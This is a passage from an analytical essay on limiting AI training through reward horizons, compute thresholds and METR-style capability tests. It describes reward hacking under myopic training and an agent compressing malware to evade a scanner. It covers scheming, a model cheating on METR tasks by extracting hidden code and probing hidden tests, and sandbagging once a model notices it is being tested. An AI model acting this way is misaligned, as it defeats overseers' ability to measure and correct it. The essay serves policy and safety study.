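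In another test, the team started with a neural network that already hacked every time. Training it with MONA removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour, so the method can do more than keep an agent from discovering a hack, at least in this tiny world.

### Approval that finds out what happens next

MONA's protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. In the loan task, the team replaced the monitor's score with approval based on a loan decision. A frozen copy of a model, which training no longer changed, read the model's finished summary and made the decision, and the summary received the reward for it. The training still credited each step only with its own reward, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, now to influence the frozen model.

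Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of constructing approval roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the approval | What limits the protection |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The overseer has to see why the action helps |
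| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and approve it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | With a perfect simulator, the incentives resemble those of ordinary RL |
| The agent finishes the task for real, and the approval repeats the calculation of ordinary RL | None remains |

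They recommend the second method for many cases and used it in the two language-model experiments. The frozen model is an example of the fourth. Someone using any of the six would declare one reward per action and a horizon of one step, although the last is ordinary RL.

The checks in the previous section would miss some of these. An inspector who changed the final score of a saved rollout would detect the last method, because the approval is calculated from that score, but would not detect the frozen model, which finishes the task in a separate run. The frozen model also provides no learned forecast whose training labels an inspector could trace. A declaration would need to state whether the grading software continues the task after the action it is scoring, either in a simulator, in a copy of the workspace or with another model. An inspector could see this in the grading code.

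*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined learned approval. In the data that the DeepMind team released for a neural-network version of the camera world, ordinary RL hacked in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never hacked and performed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers trained on recorded runs, one for the intended behaviour and one for hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it performed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

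Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The training was hundreds of times shorter than the original, and most settings had only one run. The result shows that learned approval can be much less useful than exact approval, but it does not yet show whether learned approval stays safe once the agent becomes competent.

### How long one step may be

Farquhar and colleagues say that a step ends with a reward or with "a response from the environment which the policy could condition on". By this definition, each of R1-Zero's long answers was a single step, so applying MONA without an approval reward would not have changed its training.

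A one-step horizon can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step. In the second step of the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are often easier to detect, provided that each step is no longer than the largest unit developers can evaluate accurately. A step should also be too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm. They suggest one turn of dialogue or one web request as natural units. They say the safe length may be very short and hard to determine for systems far more capable than people.

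They suspect that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of the same total length, because the agent can react to what happens in between, but they also consider very long single steps very hard to evaluate. A limit on the reward horizon, like a cap on tool calls, would give developers a reason to pack more commands into each step, so a rule would also have to limit what happens within a step.

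Developers could also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, training counts the rewards over the next M steps and adds an approval reward for the prospects after that. Unlike a discount factor, this gives later rewards no direct weight, but they can still have an indirect effect when M is greater than 1. With M = 2, the reward for step 3 affects how the agent learns to act at step 2. The results of step 1 depend on what the agent does at step 2, so the reward for step 3 also influences what it learns to do at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be more benign than direct optimisation over a long horizon, though they find its effects hard to predict.

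A shorter reward horizon M is usually safer, but not always. In one constructed three-step problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon can stumble into a multi-step reward hack if the first steps happen to earn reward immediately. The paper describes this as much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

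### The cost of relying on the overseer

The overseer's understanding limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The best players thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it. Ordinary RL could reinforce it because the rules of Go determine who won. MONA excludes such discoveries along with harmful strategies that people wouldn't understand, so it is most attractive when nobody can reliably tell whether an outcome is good.

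In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring rather than MONA for existing systems. They argued for developing MONA anyway because an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it. Suppose an agent learns to make money by emailing ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If ordinary RL punishes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not look more useful to the overseer.

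One-step training also requires more evaluation. An agent that takes 64 turns to repair a program would need 64 judgements per episode, while ordinary RL needs only one run of the program's tests. The extra judging adds to the competitive disadvantage that leads Cohen to call for international coordination.

### Whether the same behaviour comes back

Critics object that the horizon makes no difference in itself. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. A matching reward for ordinary RL is

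R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The best policy for this reward over the long term is the same as the best policy for the approval one step at a time. In the previous section's example, where an agent could take 1 immediately or wait two steps for 10, suppose that the approval is 1 for taking the 1 and 10 for each step of waiting and for collecting the 10. With γ = 1, the formula gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 10, which are exactly the task's original rewards. If long-term planning helps an agent to earn those rewards, it also helps the agent to work out which actions the overseer will approve.

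Defenders of approval reply that the two kinds of training respond differently to mistakes. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available, and training over a long horizon will push the agent toward that plan. With approval, an overseer would have to approve of the individual steps leading to the disaster. The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its rewards. If it can inflate a later reward, ordinary RL teaches it to work toward doing so, while one-step training gives it no reason to prepare.

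Critics answer that to train a highly capable agent, an overseer must predict the consequences of its actions in detail, and that such predictions expose the overseer to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda planned for the later chapters. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, is partly persuaded by it, and approves. A prediction too vague to persuade the overseer may also be too vague to teach the agent to write a good novel. The frozen-model result is some evidence for the critics, since a more accurate way of finding out what would happen next brought the hack back. In the programming experiment, though, a score that ignored the quality of the final code was enough to train a useful model, so approval doesn't always need to be detailed.

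Even if MONA worked as intended, the model might think further ahead than its training rewards cover. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of myopic training and warned that a model might learn to do its own optimisation as it runs. They accept that a model with a "character" from other training might pursue hacks that RL never encouraged. They also point out that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs despite being trained only to predict the next token. A short training horizon therefore doesn't prevent coherent behaviour over many steps, although such behaviour isn't the same as having long-term goals.

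### When the declared horizon is not the real one

A developer can set γ = 0 and still select for behaviour that increases later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
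|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by 1, so a truly myopic agent should defect, even though always defecting earns −0.5 per step and always cooperating earns 0. Agents trained with a simple RL algorithm and γ = 0 did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, agents often cooperated, because copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores and survived. This happened even when selection used only one step, since a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and benefits from it.

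Changing the algorithm could have the same effect without any selection. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although γ was still 0. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly saw the rewards for repeated defection (−0.5) and repeated cooperation (0), which made cooperation look at least as good.

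Moving each copy to a different environment at every step reduced the problem, because the benefit of a copy's cooperation then went to another copy. Cooperation fell close to its original level in most tests but stayed as high as 20% in one setting. Moving copies between environments did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks and also changed users' interests faster.

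These agents were tiny, and the one in the dilemma had a single adjustable number. But developers of language models also train several versions and keep the best. If a developer trains ten versions with a one-step horizon and keeps the one that does best on 50-turn tasks, it selects for success over 50 turns. One choice among ten is much weaker than repeated selection throughout training, but a declaration that gave only γ would omit both. The developer would also have to report how it selected versions and how long the tasks used for selection were.

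In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, such as a single conversation, from the span over which training actually pressures the model to earn reward. Krueger and colleagues' agents had a nominal span of one step but a longer actual span. A limit on the nominal span would not limit the actual span unless an inspector confirmed that they were the same.

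Carlsmith is mainly concerned with goals that extend beyond even the actual span. A model with such a goal might perform well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems, which he calls scheming. He thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes scheming more likely, whether developers use long episodes or "short episodes aimed at inducing long-term optimization". MONA could fall into the second group if the overseer rewards actions for their usefulness over months. Its experiments don't address this because they tested only whether a model hacked the task it had trained on, not what goals it had or how it would behave in a longer task.

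## Compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and in a draft treaty

A developer can report its reward settings accurately and still understate the time horizon its training selects for. Regulators already use a measure that avoids this problem. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), doesn't depend on what the developer rewards. The European Union imposes duties above a compute threshold. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would impose bans at lower thresholds.

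### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced models, and so belongs in this group, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, but may still train and sell it.

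The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission applies the law, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Developers should estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They give the estimate, which may be off by up to 30%, to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total, because any later training they do adds to it.

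A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot rely on planned safeguards. The guidelines strongly advise the developer to supply any other information that bears on capability, including training techniques, expected context length and expected tool use. A developer could therefore already submit something like a tool-call figure under the EU procedure, but only as evidence of how capable the model is.

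### Which training counts

For a large language model, the guidelines offer a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is compute, P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. Developers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use and the average utilisation.

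The general rule in the guidelines' annex on counting is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, explicitly including compute used to generate private synthetic data. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The annex does not mention RL by name, but the same rule presumably covers rollouts, including the trajectories that QwenGyre generates but leaves out of its updates.

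| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating rollouts, including discarded ones | Presumably, as private synthetic data |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a reward model or value network | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |

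The Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute used to train reward models and value networks. This exemption is awkward for anyone concerned about planning, because these models can supply long-range forecasts. It is unclear whether the exemption also covers the long runs from which the models learned.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model.

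### The EU threshold at the end of 2026

The 10²⁵ threshold appears to have stayed unchanged through 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. The European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave 10²⁵ at that time.

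An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned, the National Law Review reported. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August, which concerned safety, security, transparency and copyright. As of October, the Commission had not asked for technical standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps updating. The 2025 guidelines therefore probably remain the main reference for counting compute.

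### The three limits in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and research. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same limits.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
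| Above 10²² FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, any training | Prohibited |

Before a monitored run, the developer submits all its code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

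Post-training means any training after pre-training, including RL, and any training at all on a model created before the treaty. Post-training has its own limit because of those older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so nobody can prevent their use, but a treaty could stop people from improving them substantially. If the only limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train one of these models further with nearly that much additional compute.

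The draft treaty is much stricter than the EU about post-training. Under the EU's rules, a company could modify another company's model, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, using up to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before becoming responsible for the result. That is 33 times the treaty's limit on post-training. The treaty's definitions leave open whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. The EU counts a developer's own training compute cumulatively, and the treaty's negotiators could do the same.

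### One million rollouts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on one million rollouts of 60,000 tokens each, or 6 × 10¹⁰ tokens in total. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only some of its parameters.

Generating them: 2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹⁰) = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training on them: 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹⁰) = 1.44 × 10²² FLOP

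The total is about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for the run, but the run would use about a fifth of the compute at which the post-training ban begins. Under the EU's rules, it would add 0.2% of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to the model's total.

These rollouts are as long as those in the three hypothetical training runs in the first section. All three runs would therefore use the same compute, 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, even though the credit-assignment horizon is 1 turn for one long answer without tools, 40 turns for 40 tool calls with one final reward, and 1 turn for 40 calls with a reward each.

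The calculation leaves out the text the tools return. If the tools returned as much text as the model wrote, and the model trained on the whole record, the total would roughly double. The calculation also assumes that the software saves the model's internal state between calls. If it discarded that state and the model reread its whole history after each call, the rereading alone would add about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP and push the run over the ban's threshold. Tool calls can therefore increase compute, but only because of how the software works, and an efficient developer would avoid the increase.

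The same arithmetic shows that RL can use little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training. If they averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and the model had as many active parameters as in the example, the RL used roughly 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the total for DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. RL on this scale would be less than 1% of that total, yet it made R1-Zero about five times as accurate on a competition mathematics test.

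### The case for counting compute, and the objections

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its team would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model. They can estimate compute before a run starts, and it roughly tracks both capability and cost. Outsiders can also verify compute by monitoring chips, since frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a few companies control most of their production. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with the equivalent of as few as 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

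This kind of check works less well for post-training. The treaty would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At peak speed, 16 of these chips could complete the million-rollout run in two weeks and reach the threshold for the post-training ban in 73 days. MIRI admits that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. A small group could therefore do the million-rollout run in secret, without a large data centre.

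MIRI cites Hooker (2024), among others, for three objections to compute thresholds. The link between compute and capability is loose, since better data and algorithms can produce a stronger model with less compute. Researchers also know much less about the effects of compute in post-training and during use than in pre-training. People still disagree about how to count compute, too. For instance, the EU counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, while the draft treaty uses the higher of the actual count and the equivalent in 16-bit operations.

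MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, and newer data suggest a faster rate. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ today after two years, and an unmonitored run of 10²² would match today's 10²⁴ after a little over four. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient and let the coalition change its limits. These provisions make the treaty far more intrusive than a simple cap, but a cap would not work for long without restrictions on research.

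Efficiency gains are a reason to raise the EU's threshold but lower the treaty's. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models, and as these grow, a fixed threshold also covers many models that are no longer among them, which is an argument for raising it. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability. Reaching that level takes less compute every year, so the treaty's limits would have to fall.

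Osogami's objection that training totals leave out the compute a model uses when it runs also applies to the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this omission could weaken their treaty if developers start to get large gains from that compute. They propose to stop training before it produces a model that would be dangerous to run, because controlling everyday use would be far more intrusive. This approach works only if existing models stay safe when given better harnesses and more time to think. The treaty does not treat changes that leave the weights alone, such as prompting, as methods of creating models.

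### Compute and the four training quantities

| Measure | When it is available | Main difficulty in defining it | How to check it | Link to long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate before the run, total during and after | Which activities count | Chips, power use and records | Weak |
| Episode length | Limit before, actual lengths after | Where one episode ends | Settings and rollout logs | Moderate |
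| Tool calls per episode | Limit before, actual number after | Calls made inside code or by helpers | Harness and workspace logs | Moderate |
| Reward delay | Before, if the grading rule is fixed | What counts as a step | Grading code | Weak by itself |
| Credit-assignment horizon | Before, except for later selection of models | Learned forecasts and selection | Training code and the history of any forecaster | Strong, if accurate |

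Compute's main advantage is that an outsider can obtain some evidence of it without the developer's cooperation. Checking the other measures requires access to the company's software or logs. Disagreements about definitions also matter less for compute. The EU tolerates an error of 30% in compute estimates, whereas the invented rollout in an earlier section had between 5 and 450 tool calls depending on the counting rule.

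The credit-assignment horizon comes closest to what Cohen and colleagues want to ban, but a developer can make both this horizon and the reward delay look short by basing the reward on a forecast of later outcomes. Episode length and tool-call counts mostly describe the tasks the model trains on.

### Adding a horizon to a compute limit

A horizon limit applied on its own would cover many harmless projects. A program that learns chess from the final result has a credit-assignment horizon of dozens of moves. The EU's guidelines give a chess model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of what falls outside their scope, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A student training a simulated robot on a laptop would also exceed a limit of 10 steps. A regulator could not practically find all these projects, because their hardware would be indistinguishable from ordinary computers.

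Combining the limits would remove most of these cases. The treaty could allow post-training between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP only if the credit-assignment horizon were no longer than, say, 10 turns, unless inspectors granted an exception. This condition would fit naturally in the approved list of techniques, since inspectors already have to check the training code against it. Of the three versions of the million-rollout run, the condition would stop only the one with 40 calls and a single final reward.

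The horizon condition should add to the compute limits without relaxing them. If the treaty allowed runs above 10²³ FLOP when their horizon was short, a developer could build a forecast of distant results into an immediate reward, declare a horizon of one turn and use any amount of compute up to the overall ban. If the condition only added to the limits, a misleading horizon figure would gain the developer no more than a monitored run below 10²³ FLOP, which the draft treaty already allows.

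The European Commission could ask developers for horizon figures when they notify it of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures could help it decide which models to evaluate for risks from autonomous action. They would be less useful for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, because that depends on capability, and a model trained with short horizons may still be among the most capable.

Neither regime would apply its horizon condition to small runs, although some small runs make models much better agents. In the Kimi-Dev project, continued pre-training on 150 billion tokens took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP by the EU's formula, so the treaty would have required approval for it. But later fine-tuning on 5,016 recordings of an agent at work took only about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per pass through the data, a sixtieth of the monitoring threshold. A model with 9 billion active parameters could train on roughly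 a million software-repair rollouts of 131,000 tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would have no reason to ask about such a run, even if its credit-assignment horizon were over 60 turns throughout.

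## Thresholds on measured capability

A small training run with a long reward horizon can stay under a compute limit, and the Kimi-Dev project showed that fine-tuning on recordings can produce a capable agent with no long episodes in its RL. A regulator could avoid both problems by limiting what the model can do instead of how it is trained. AI laboratories already set such limits for themselves. The best-known general measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

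### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to finish each task as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses expert estimates or its own testers' times.

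METR then gives the model a harness with tools and runs it six times on every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. The last stage is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The fitted curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and β = 1. It should succeed on 50% of 2-hour tasks, 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds, which helps to explain why METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would take a large number of very short tasks.

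The curve predicts an average success rate and doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Human hours and machine steps

METR stresses that a time horizon is not the length of time a model can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A regulator can't infer from a 16-hour horizon how long the model's rollouts last, how many tool calls they contain, or how far back a reward reached during training. One agent might need 5 tool calls for a task, while another with the same horizon might need 500.

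Time horizon and tool-call counts differ most clearly on work that can be done in parallel. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. An agent that solved them all in one episode might make thousands of tool calls. A limit on time horizon would therefore allow the tool described in an earlier section that gives 200 documents to 200 sub-agents, but a cap of 100 responses would forbid it.

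### The state of the measure in late 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, which it had already described as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 Progress Report*.

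In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. This result is even harder to interpret than the previous one because the estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts.

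| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

None of the scoring rules is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks and gives an upper bound of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A law forbidding models with a horizon above 24 hours would have allowed Sol if cheating counted as failure, but not under the other two rules.

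*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks may deal with the 16-hour ceiling, but open-ended work needs human judges, which makes a legal threshold based on it easier to dispute.

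Even within its range, the measure depends on the choice of tasks and people. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, that error equals about five months of progress. A regulator could therefore rely more safely on the trend than on a fixed number of hours.

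The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different increases in difficulty at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

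### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer without background knowledge could do in 2 hours. Models do worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

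A 50% horizon on that work would be a few hours at most, well below METR's figure for Mythos Preview. The gap may be wider at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher. Those multiples are rough because they depend on converting scores on a general capability index into time horizons. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

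A limit based on METR's tasks would therefore stop models well before they could do a researcher's job. That might suit a regulator worried about cyberattacks. It is usually clear whether an intrusion has succeeded, so hacking probably resembles METR's tasks more than research does.

### Thresholds in the laboratories' own frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being Critical. Under version 2, from 2025, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In AI self-improvement, a model is Critical roughly if it can fully automate AI research.

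METR concluded that Sol was below the Critical level for self-improvement, but it could not base this on the time horizon. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

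Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining this and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

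These figures don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the plausible range extends well below 2. The answer may also depend on whether causes other than AI count. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

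Anthropic argues for its own position on automated research in published risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the February 2026 report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. The threshold therefore constrains Anthropic only as far as outsiders can check its argument, and company policy determines their access.

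A threshold of this kind also triggers late. A company can measure how much a model speeds up research only after its researchers have used the model for some time, but it can measure the model's time horizon as soon as the model exists.

### What a regulator gains and loses by testing the model

A capability threshold covers every method in earlier sections that evades the training quantities. Whether the developer trained on recordings, taught the model to pack forty commands into one call, or built a forecast of distant results into an immediate reward, a good test should show if the resulting model can do a 40-hour task. Capability is also more closely tied to harm, since an agent that learned little from training on 600-turn episodes is not very dangerous.

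Capability thresholds also have a drawback in that they ignore how a model was trained. The MONA model in the programming experiment wrote better code than the model that learned to cheat, so a capability test would rate it as more dangerous. Cohen's sealed agent, BoMAI, would exceed any capability threshold if someone built a powerful version, although its designers' safety argument doesn't depend on its being weak.

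The result is also available only after some of the training has happened. METR's evaluation takes around a thousand runs and typically at least one to two weeks. METR does not cover every model, and its time-horizon page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure. A developer could shorten the delay by testing saved copies during training, but each copy would already have whatever ability the test found. Cohen and his co-authors reject this approach for capable planners because they think such tests cannot be both safe and informative.

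A model that recognises a test can also do badly on purpose. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5, partly by reviewing the model's written reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its test environment, and warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. It added that a test before release cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A limit on episode length doesn't have this weakness, because an inspector reads the length from the training settings, which don't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

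These weaknesses differ enough that a regulator could use both measures. Before a run, the developer would declare its episode limits and credit-assignment horizon. A long horizon would lead to more frequent tests of saved copies, and whether the run could continue would depend on the results. The declared numbers would only have to be good enough to schedule tests, and a developer whose chess program raised a false alarm would lose some time to testing but could keep the project. A developer who declared a misleadingly short horizon could still avoid the early tests, so a large amount of compute would have to trigger them as well.

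### The missing data on training horizon and time horizon

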